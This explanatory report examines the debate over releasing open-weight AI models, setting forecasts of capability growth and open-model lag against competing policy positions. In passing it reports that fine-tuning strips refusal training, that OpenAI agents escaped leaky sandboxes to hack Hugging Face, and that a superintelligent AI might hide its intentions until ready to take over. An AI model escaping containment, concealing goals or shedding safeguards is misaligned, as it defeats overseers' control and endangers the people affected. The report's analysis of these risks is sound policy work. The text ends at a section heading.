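# Open-weight AI and the dispute over future capability: how forecasts shape positions on release

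## What open weights are and why the release decision depends on forecasts

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through an app or a paid interface. People who work on AI disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of the most capable existing models, known as the frontier, and much of the disagreement is about models that nobody has built yet.

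A language model puts its input through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The largest models have a trillion or more. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the finished weights gets the result of that spending for free, though they still need hardware to run the model. They can also train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

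Bengio and colleagues describe seven degrees of openness. At the most closed, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. Users can reach Midjourney v7 through one application, programmers can send requests to Claude 4 from their own software, and OpenAI's customers can fine-tune GPT-5 on OpenAI's terms. These four levels all count as closed. Users can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, which makes those models open-weight. A few developers also publish the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use. Only a release that includes the weights, data and code, with no restrictions, is open source in the usual sense, so most models that people call "open source" are really open-weight. Brookings, a Washington think tank that favours open-weight models, makes the same distinction.

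The weights matter more for policy than the unreleased data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that reproducing a model from scratch requires the training data, but repurposing it requires only the weights. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. The paper cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

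### What both sides accept

Nobody can recall released weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think that this stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, while the developer of an open one can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse a release. Waiting therefore preserves both options, but everyone who would have used the model goes without it in the meantime.

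People can also remove the safeguards meant to stop misuse. Some of these, such as input and output filters and account monitoring, run on the developer's servers, and a person who downloads the weights doesn't install them. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to do this, and other research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. One skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and repost it for everybody else to use.

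The very largest models need a great deal of computing power to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Removing hazardous material from the data before training also gives longer-lasting protection than safeguards added afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that it can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively, although it may also remove some useful ability. Tse and colleagues note that it gives no protection when a user supplies the missing information through a search tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded in its November update that safeguards for open-weight models remained immature. Attackers still get past the safeguards on closed models at a high rate, but a closed developer can see some of the attacks and respond.

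Open weights also have benefits that closed models cannot fully match. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. A developer can adapt one to a minority language that no large company serves. Researchers who study how models work internally, many of them safety researchers, need the weights because paid interfaces don't expose enough. A business that can switch between models or host its own is harder for a vendor to lock in.

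People who favour quite different policies make these points. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the text of an industry letter in favour of open weights, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Anthropic makes the closed Claude models and wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, but its chief executive called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in a July 2026 company statement.

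"Open-weight advocates" and "safety researchers" are labels for positions, and the people who hold those positions overlap. Tse and Galeev work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and wrote their framework with staff of Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the open-weight GLM models. Z.ai gave its GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then opened paid access, and published the weights last. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found the research on misuse too thin to establish how much risk open models add. Kapoor and Bommasani later joined the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Their co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser to the report, as were Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, both known for warning about advanced AI. Contributors to the report do not necessarily share all its conclusions.

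### Marginal risk and the capability threshold

Once people agree that open weights carry both risks and benefits, the next question is how much risk a particular release adds. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as how much a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. A model that explains how to pick a lock may look alarming in a test, but publishing it adds little risk if a web search gives the same explanation.

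Kapoor and colleagues built a procedure around this idea. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, lists its steps. The analyst specifies a threat, then works out how much of it exists without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst then gives evidence of what the release would add, asks how hard the addition is to defend against, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions.

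How much a new model appears to add depends on the baseline. A strong model may add a great deal compared with web search, but may seem to add almost nothing compared with closed models that anyone can pay to use, if the comparison ignores those models' filters and their providers' ability to ban accounts. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that results can mislead when evaluators do not share a baseline, and that agreeing on one is often difficult.

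Bengio and colleagues themselves raise a second problem, which is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer approves any release that raises risk by less than 5% over what is already available, and that each new model raises it by 3%. Every model would be approved, but after twenty releases the risk would be about 80% higher than at the start (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81), because each approved model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, as well as each release.

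The marginal risk of a release also depends partly on what other developers will do next. Holding a model back delays public access to its capabilities by four months if a rival will publish an equally capable model by then, or by three years if no rival will catch up sooner.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which whoever sets the threshold judges free access to a model to be dangerous. Many AI companies have written such thresholds into their safety policies. Zhang describes these as if-then commitments: if tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, the company must apply a measure it named in advance, which can go as far as not releasing the model. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for an open-weight release than for a closed model, since more people can get at the weights and nobody can supervise them. They also want the tests to measure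 what a capable team could get the model to do after fine-tuning, which may be considerably more than it does at release.

### A simple model of growth and lag

This subsection uses a simplified model made for this report. It is meant to separate some quantities that people in the debate tend to conflate.

Let F(t) be the capability of the frontier at time t, and let it grow at a steady rate g. Open-weight models follow the same path after a lag, L, which is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Open-weight capability at time t is then F(t − L). Let C* be the capability threshold above which free access does serious harm. If the frontier reaches C* at time T, open-weight models reach it at T + L. At any moment, they are g × L below the frontier.

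One scale for measuring the gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158. Suppose that the frontier gains 15 points a year, a round figure near its recent pace, and that the lag is four months. The gap is then 15 × 4/12, or 5 points. If growth doubles to 30 points a year, the gap doubles to 10 points, but the lag is still four months.

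The table adds an assumption for illustration only, that C* lies 20 points above today's frontier.

| Growth per year | Gap between open and closed | Frontier reaches C* | Open-weight models reach C* | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 2.5 points | in 32 months | in 36 months | 4 months |
| 15 points | 5 points | in 16 months | in 20 months | 4 months |
| 30 points | 10 points | in 8 months | in 12 months | 4 months |

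The growth rate determines when the dangerous capability arrives, and the lag determines how long it is available only through closed interfaces. During that time, defenders can use it before everyone else has it, for instance to find and repair flaws in software. A wider gap in points doesn't necessarily give them more time. In the bottom row, open-weight models trail by four times as many points as in the top row, but the time between the two crossings is the same, and defenders have two years less to prepare from today.

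The model's predictions don't perfectly match what Epoch AI has measured. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, while the model predicts a gap of 5. Most of the mismatch comes from what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one as soon as the difference between them could plausibly be noise (when the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled data sets). The four-month lag is therefore the time to reach something closer to a statistical tie than to a win. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag rises to six months and the predicted gap to 7.5 points. The lag also varies by skill. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

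Other simplifications matter more for policy. Defenders can use the lag only if somebody notices that the frontier has crossed C*. If testers need two months to confirm this, a four-month lag leaves defenders two months. The lag also depends on release decisions. An open-weight developer lengthens it by holding back its best model, at least until a competitor publishes an equally capable one.

The threshold C* can also rise, because a society that patches its software faster, or screens orders for synthetic DNA, can tolerate more capable models being openly available. If C* rises by r points a year and is now D points above the frontier, open-weight models reach it after (D + gL)/(g − r) years. With the figures from the middle row and defences that gain 5 points a year, this takes 30 months instead of 20. If r equals or exceeds g, open-weight models never reach it. Tse and colleagues state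 the same condition in words, writing that open release lowers net risk only if defences can adapt faster than open-weight models improve and spread to attackers.

The debate over release therefore depends on three questions of fact: how fast the frontier will improve, how far behind open-weight models will follow, and how much harm a given level of capability does once everyone has it. Two people can agree on the first two and still want opposite policies because one places C* just above today's models and the other places it far beyond anything likely in the next decade. Benchmarks provide some evidence about growth and lag but much less about harm, since an ECI score measures how well a model does on tests, and no score is known to correspond to C*.

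## The case that progress will be gradual and open release can continue

Yann LeCun, Nathan Lambert, and the co-authors Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose broad restrictions on open-weight models. All four expect AI to change the world more gradually than the heads of the leading AI companies do, but for different reasons. LeCun thinks the kind of model behind today's chatbots cannot reach human-level intelligence. Lambert thinks these models will keep improving but won't set off a runaway acceleration of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models could improve at almost any rate, but think products and working habits would still change slowly. One can accept any of these arguments without accepting the others, and some support open release more strongly than others.

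### Whether language models can reach human-level intelligence

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded AMI Labs. He criticises large language models (LLMs), which generate text by predicting the next word. In October 2026 he told a meeting in Seoul that this method does well on predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he offers as evidence that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours.

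LeCun gave a fuller version of this argument in a keynote at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He says LLMs store facts and repeat them at the right moment, except in coding and mathematics, where they can invent new things "a little bit". A computer can check whether a program works or a proof holds, so a model can improve by trial and error. He thinks self-improvement hardly applies anywhere else, and that human-level intelligence will take much longer than two or three years.

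LeCun expects AI to keep advancing, with another revolution coming from "world models" that learn to predict the consequences of actions. His design predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel. In October 2025 he said that LLMs would be outdated within five years, as 심 reported in *세계 4대 AI 석학의 충고* for the Korean daily Kukmin Ilbo. He has a large stake in this forecast, since AMI Labs exists to build world models and, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), raised €1 billion to do it.

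LeCun's case for open release rests on his view that LLMs spread existing knowledge and create very little. He therefore likens limiting access to them to limiting access to the printing press, and calls people who want to do so medieval obscurantists. In April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its ability to find flaws in software, he called the reaction "BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX (2026). After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky. On 22 November he wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been "hyping the dangers" since 2019 to make open models illegal. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario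 Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports both this accusation and Amodei's statement that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights.

Amodei's motives aren't evidence of how dangerous a model is. The larger problem for LeCun is that the misuse people fear most from a Mythos-level model falls within his own exception, the small area where he agrees that LLMs are smart and can improve themselves. Finding and exploiting a software flaw is largely a coding task, a computer can check whether the attack worked, and a model doesn't need to understand the physical world to break into a hospital's network.

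LeCun makes a separate argument about misuse, that society copes. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told an audience at the VivaTech trade fair that email brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those too. He may be right about cyberattacks, but this is a claim about defences and doesn't follow from what he says about the limits of LLMs. His explanation of the Hugging Face attack is also less reassuring for open weights than for closed ones, because OpenAI can repair its sandboxes, but anyone who downloads a model can choose to run it without one. His forecast is a better reply to fears of a superhuman AI that escapes control than to fears about publishing a very good hacking tool.

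### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Code may be a special case, but it is also what AI companies use to build AI. Models that write good code could help produce better models, which would write better code. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and some expect it to end in an "intelligence explosion".

Lambert, an AI researcher, disagreed in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026. He says an explosion requires that models can keep producing better models, that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the one before, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it goes. He accepts that models are already central to their own development, but thinks three sources of friction will prevent the rest.

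Automated research is good at narrow targets, such as lowering a model's error on a fixed test. A lower error doesn't guarantee a more useful model, and the best human researchers spend their time getting many ideas to work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, where it is easy to damage the model's other abilities. Software for designing AI models automatically raised similar hopes during his doctorate, but it never changed his job.

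Adding more AI agents also brings diminishing returns. Copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, and somebody has to think of work for them. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents. Some can manage 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many people could come up with 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction p of a job can be split among N workers and the rest cannot, the job goes faster by a factor of

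1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose that 90% of AI research can be split among agents working in parallel (the figure is invented, since Lambert gives none). Ten agents then make research about 5 times faster, a hundred make it about 9 times faster, and ten thousand make it just under 10 times faster, which is the limit however many agents are added.

The third friction is organisational. Companies have limited computing power, and people argue over who gets it. Lambert doubts that any company will hand billions of dollars' worth of it to AI agents to use without supervision.

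Lambert therefore expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight. The weak point in his argument is the assumption that the fraction of research that cannot be split up consists mostly of human judgement and stays about the same size. If models learn to do 90% of that remaining work as well, p, the fraction that can be split up, rises from 90% to 99%, and ten thousand agents make research about 99 times faster instead of 10. His argument depends on whether models can learn research judgement. His experience of training models gives him reasons to doubt that they can, but it doesn't prove that they can't.

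Lambert's argument for linear progress counts against a sudden jump that leaves nobody time to react, but it doesn't show that dangerous capabilities are far away. He himself expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years and thinks AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers. Even steady growth eventually takes frontier models past any fixed capability threshold, and open-weight models follow.

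### How slowly capabilities turn into economic effects

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to have large effects. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and they argue that each has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

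AI products take time to develop because learning from real-world use is slow and expensive. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in much the same way, since better software allows more driving, which yields data for better software. But that process took more than two decades because every round had to be safe enough for real roads. Products can also fail in ways that tests miss. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

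Adoption is slower still. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is following the same pattern. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures are two years old, but they still illustrate why the number of users or downloads is a poor measure of how much has changed.

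The two authors also suggest some limits on how fast methods can improve, such as the cost of computing power and the field's habit of crowding around fashionable ideas. But they accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. Evidence that firms were handing over consequential work within months would therefore count against their conclusion, but a new benchmark record would not. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, has written a reply.

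### Misuse and the case against nonproliferation

These arguments alone would be a weak defence of open release, because a criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out, even though a hospital may need years to adopt it.

Kapoor and Narayanan make this point themselves in a second essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of the economy but rejected their view of safety. They answered that the two views rest on different arguments. The economic argument depends on slow adoption, while the argument about misuse depends on how well society can prepare and on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

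Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software that finds flaws in other software. One such tool, a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download these tools, which for years have found flaws on a scale no human could match. They ended up helping defenders, who could run them on their own systems with better access than any attacker had. Kapoor and Narayanan think language models extend this shift to automated flaw-finding, which society has already largely absorbed.

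The 2025 essay also argues that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. A marketer and a fraudster can send a model the same request for a persuasive email, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the email. In biology, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to get. If these outside defences provide most of the protection, publishing a model's weights removes only a weak layer of it.

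Kapoor and Narayanan think the transition could be rough. When the internet was young, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites, and this time the two expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

They nevertheless reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous capabilities out of most hands. Nuclear nonproliferation works to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public knowledge and a capable state can match the frontier within months. They say the gap between the best models and those the public can use is "at most a few months, not years". Enforcing a longer delay would mean restricting open weights, then paid access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They expect the powers needed to enforce these restrictions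 to grow and to stay. American governments tried something similar with encryption software. They imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of one programmer, but courts and later administrations undid the restrictions.

They also call nonproliferation brittle, because it relies on a single chokepoint. A cheaper way to train models or a theft of weights could suddenly defeat the policy, and a society that had counted on it would face the capability unprepared. Concentrating AI in a few companies also creates a weakness, because a flaw in one widely used model exposes everyone who depends on it.

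The claim about months applies while developers are mostly free to publish their weights, and a rule that stopped them could make the delay longer. An American rule would do little by itself, though, while Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the downsides of such a rule would be too great, which is more a judgement about trade-offs than a fact about technology. They partly agree that a few months can still be useful, since they say that well-run testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

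Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their own alternative, resilience, requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they call the results so far "underwhelming". If governments remain this slow, open-weight models may become dangerous before the defences exist. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments must become better at ordinary policymaking. A supporter of restrictions could cite the same slow progress as a reason to restrict release while the defences are built.

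### The alarms over GPT-2 and GPT-4

People who favour open release often also argue from experience. The claim that a model is too dangerous to publish is older than ChatGPT, as Alcolea (2026) notes in *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*, and the predicted disasters have not followed.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that now looks very weak, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It published larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

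The alarm over GPT-4 in 2023 was different because OpenAI never published that model's weights. People worried about what would happen when open models caught up, and Lambert recalls biological weapons as a particular concern. Amodei testified in July 2023 at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing recorded in *Oversight of A.I* (2023). NDTV quotes him as warning that once a developer releases a model in an uncontrolled way, "it's entirely out of your hands". Lambert says open models usually lag by 6 to 18 months, which would have made a GPT-4-level model available to everyone by September 2024 at the latest. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he wrote in April 2026 that both waves of alarm "came and went". Many people had expected disinformation to become the reason for holding models back, but he says it had other bottlenecks. He may mean that writing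 false stories was never as hard as getting people to see and believe them.

Lambert points out, however, that open-weight image models have long caused unacceptable harm by letting people make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent. These models are still readily available.

The usual reply is that false alarms about weak models are little evidence of how risky strong ones will be. Amodei's testimony fits this reply and is consistent with GPT-4-level models being harmless, because he told the senators that the open models of 2023 posed fairly limited risks and that he was worried about where things were heading.

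An example with invented numbers shows how much the two episodes can prove. Suppose that in 2019 somebody gave a 20% chance to each of five possibilities: free access becomes dangerous at the level of GPT-2, of GPT-4, of Mythos or of some still stronger model, or it never does. The first two have now been ruled out, so the chance of each of the other three, including both "never" and "Mythos-level", has risen to about 33%.

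Earlier alarms that proved wrong give some reason to doubt new warnings from the same people, if they still use the same methods. But this record only weakens their testimony, and anyone can still test directly what a new model does.

Lambert doesn't base his case on the record either. He writes that cyber abuse may be "a red line" that makes it "morally grey" to release open-weight models above some level of capability. He finds this threat much more tangible than the ones people raised about GPT-4, because the weaknesses in software already exist. He also argues that open-weight developers may keep up better in cybersecurity than in fields that need private expertise, since coding skill can come largely from public material such as the programs on GitHub.

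But he stresses that weights are only part of a working system. A user also needs the surrounding tools and, by his rough estimate, about $10,000 of computing a day, which rules out most teenagers but not organised crime or states. He was also unsure how much progress defenders could make in repairing software while Mythos stayed private. He reassessed his position in October 2026.

### The policies these authors favour

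LeCun wants governments to help build open models, and has said so since at least 2023. That year he told a Senate committee that he favoured the free exchange of "open source code, and trained models", in the words of NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. He now promotes Project Tapestry, in which countries and companies would train a shared model together by exchanging parameters while keeping their data at home. He wants open models because he expects AI assistants to filter most of what people read and hear, and he doesn't want a handful of American and Chinese companies to control them. When the United States blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, he responded, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", TechCentral.ie reports.

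In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call for public funding of defensive measures, including AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and extending rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. In biology, they want better screening of synthetic DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in safeguards. They would also require more transparency from AI developers and protect outside safety researchers from legal action.

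Before any regulation, Lambert wants researchers to establish whether open-weight models really keep pace in cybersecurity, as opposed to coding in general. He also wants an independent assessment of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that lets selected partners use Mythos to secure their software. If open models are keeping up and the defensive benefits prove small, he would monitor specific capabilities and, if necessary, regulate them. He opposes any general ban on open models because he thinks a country that imposed one would lose its influence over the technology, probably for good, and the technology's centre would move to another country.

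In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting competition through open models "cautiously" for now, because it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared. They distinguish it from resilience measures that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection. They also want governments to be better prepared to change course if AI develops differently than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

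## The case that progress will be rapid and the strongest models need testing before release

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of resilience works only if governments build defences before open-weight models become dangerous. Many AI safety researchers, and the heads of some leading AI companies, doubt there will be time. They argue that models keep getting more capable, and that AI is taking over more of the research that produces better AI, so progress will speed up. Open-weight developers match each new capability within months and users strip out the safeguards, so a dangerous capability reaches everyone soon after it first appears.

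This conclusion would hold even if Lambert is right that progress will be steady. But automation affects how long defenders have to prepare, and it is the step that people dispute most.

### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei bases his claim that capability keeps rising on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. He wrote in June 2026 that the pattern had held for over a decade and that another year or two of it would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

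The evidence on automated research is more recent. Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, describes PostTrainBench in his newsletter *Import AI 468*. The benchmark tests how well an AI system can improve an open-weight model. Locus, a system from the startup Intology, scored 44.7% and beat every other AI agent in the comparison. With a huge amount of computing power, it also beat the human baseline. In autumn 2026, the research organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the difference.

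Lambert can accept the Locus result, since he already grants that automated research does well on narrow targets. METR's estimate is harder to reconcile with his forecast of roughly linear progress. But it covers only one company and only tasks that somebody has already specified, and Lambert thinks the bottleneck is deciding what to work on.

There is less dispute about the later steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the lead of closed models at about six months. After OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, users posted hundreds of versions with the refusals removed, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

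### AI Futures' reply to Narayanan and Kapoor

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers the first of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI. When it wrote the reply in the summer of 2025, it expected a self-improvement loop to begin between 2027 and 2035. It thinks that by the end of that loop, models would be able to do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say AI can't.

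Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation would increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. AI Futures agrees that there will be no such moment, but says that continuous progress can still be extremely fast.

The two sides disagree more about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples come from cautious institutions such as hospitals, while AI Futures thinks the most aggressive users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. This figure doesn't show how much those doctors relied on the answers. AI Futures has a better argument about AI companies, which face little regulation and start using their own models at once. A self-improvement loop could run entirely inside such a company, even if hospitals adopt AI slowly.

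AI Futures also disputes the lesson that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from the slow development of self-driving cars. It argues that because a teenager learns to drive in a few months, the delay must come from how many examples the software needs, and it sees no reason why AI can't learn from as few examples as a person does, or fewer. LeCun uses the same comparison to argue that language models lack something fundamental. The comparison shows that much faster learning is possible but not when AI will achieve it, and AI Futures relies on its separate forecasts for dates.

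The group accepts that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI remains close to human level. It doubts they would work against something much more capable, just as a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from a determined intelligence agency. It also thinks better defences don't solve the problem of misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, because if the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned, neither protects anyone.

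AI Futures is closer to its opponents on open models than its forecasts might suggest. It doesn't recommend banning them while leaving companies' AI alone, and believes that few safety groups, if any, do. It expects company systems to become dangerous long before open ones and is happy to concentrate on the companies. Nonproliferation, in its view, mostly means regulating corporations or agreeing treaties between countries. But it rejects the claim that spreading AI more widely makes society more resilient. It argues by analogy that a government that suddenly needed to tighten sanctions on a terrorist group would find this easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

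### Whether open models matter if progress is very fast

*AI 2027* mentions open source once, as something that activists talk about. A 2025 forum post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't...*, objects that this leaves out much of the danger. In February 2028 of the scenario, a closed model can plan the creation of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models trail by a year, as the post assumes, anyone could download that ability in February 2029. The post also asks why companies in the scenario fear losing control of their 2027 models, yet nobody worries a year later about equally capable open models run without precautions.

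Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied in the comments. He wasn't confident, but he thought that by the time such an open model appeared, closed systems would be strong enough to find a terrorist group before it attacked, or to limit the damage if the attack succeeded. During an intelligence explosion, he wrote, a year is "so long that it means irrelevance". If automation made research ten times as fast, to use a hypothetical figure, a model one year behind would lag by ten years of progress at today's pace.

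The older models would still be dangerous. Kokotajlo's answer depends on somebody using the stronger systems to monitor everyone else on a scale he calls unprecedented. It also depends on the explosion happening. If progress is fast enough to produce dangerous models but too slow to produce systems that can protect against them, open models matter much more. People who expect extremely rapid progress can therefore be less worried about open weights than people who expect moderately rapid progress.

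The forum author adds that slowing the frontier could make misuse more likely, because people would wait longer for defensive systems while open models that are already dangerous stayed in circulation. Kokotajlo was less worried about viruses in the near term because he thinks few groups want to make them. He said he would worry much more if someone showed him, for instance, ten groups that wanted to make one and lacked only the know-how.

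Many of the defences that AI companies describe, including refusal training, filters and account bans, work only if attackers don't have the weights. They don't help against an open model that reaches the same level of capability six months later.

### Misuse and loss of control

The dangers in these arguments are misuse and loss of control, which depend on different forecasts. Misuse means a person uses a model to do harm. It requires only a model that gives substantial help with something like hacking or making a weapon, and people who want that help. Loss of control means an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it. This is a serious threat only if models can carry out long plans and resist correction, and developers have failed to align them.

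Publishing the weights matters most for misuse, because it determines who has the tool. Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why it matters less for loss of control. The first is that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with open models aren't undermining a solution that the companies already have. The second is that if the companies do find a solution, people will have about six months to prepare, with help from the companies' systems, before open models catch up.

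Others consider open models at least as dangerous here. Most research on controlling AI assumes that the developer wants to control it. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without precautions or deliberately give it destructive goals, and nobody can switch off every copy. The disagreement is largely about whether well-controlled systems could contain weaker ones that nobody controls. This might work in cybersecurity, where a stronger model can fix software flaws before a weaker one exploits them. Containment would be harder if the weaker system only had to release one biological virus.

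Alexander also thinks an AI takeover would come with less warning than criminal misuse. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready, so people must prepare in advance. Criminals would start with smaller attacks, since AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. He expects governments to panic and impose bans as soon as somebody dies. He is therefore neutral on open weights and would rather spend political effort on preventing a takeover.

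Alexander acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI helps attackers a little and the time it helps them a lot. A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the speed of progress. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If AI-assisted attacks occur at random, once every two years on average, and effectiveness doubles every four months, the nine doublings take three years and the chance of no warning attack in that time is about 22%. If effectiveness doubles every month, they take nine months and the chance is about 69%. Alexander thinks AI would also make attacks more frequent, which would lower both figures, and that hacking alone will get people's attention. Even so, a ban after the first attack would stop only later releases, so it would come too late if developers had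 already published much stronger models.

### Amodei's post of 27 July 2026

In July 2026, reports suggested that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed the letter Microsoft published in support of open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July.

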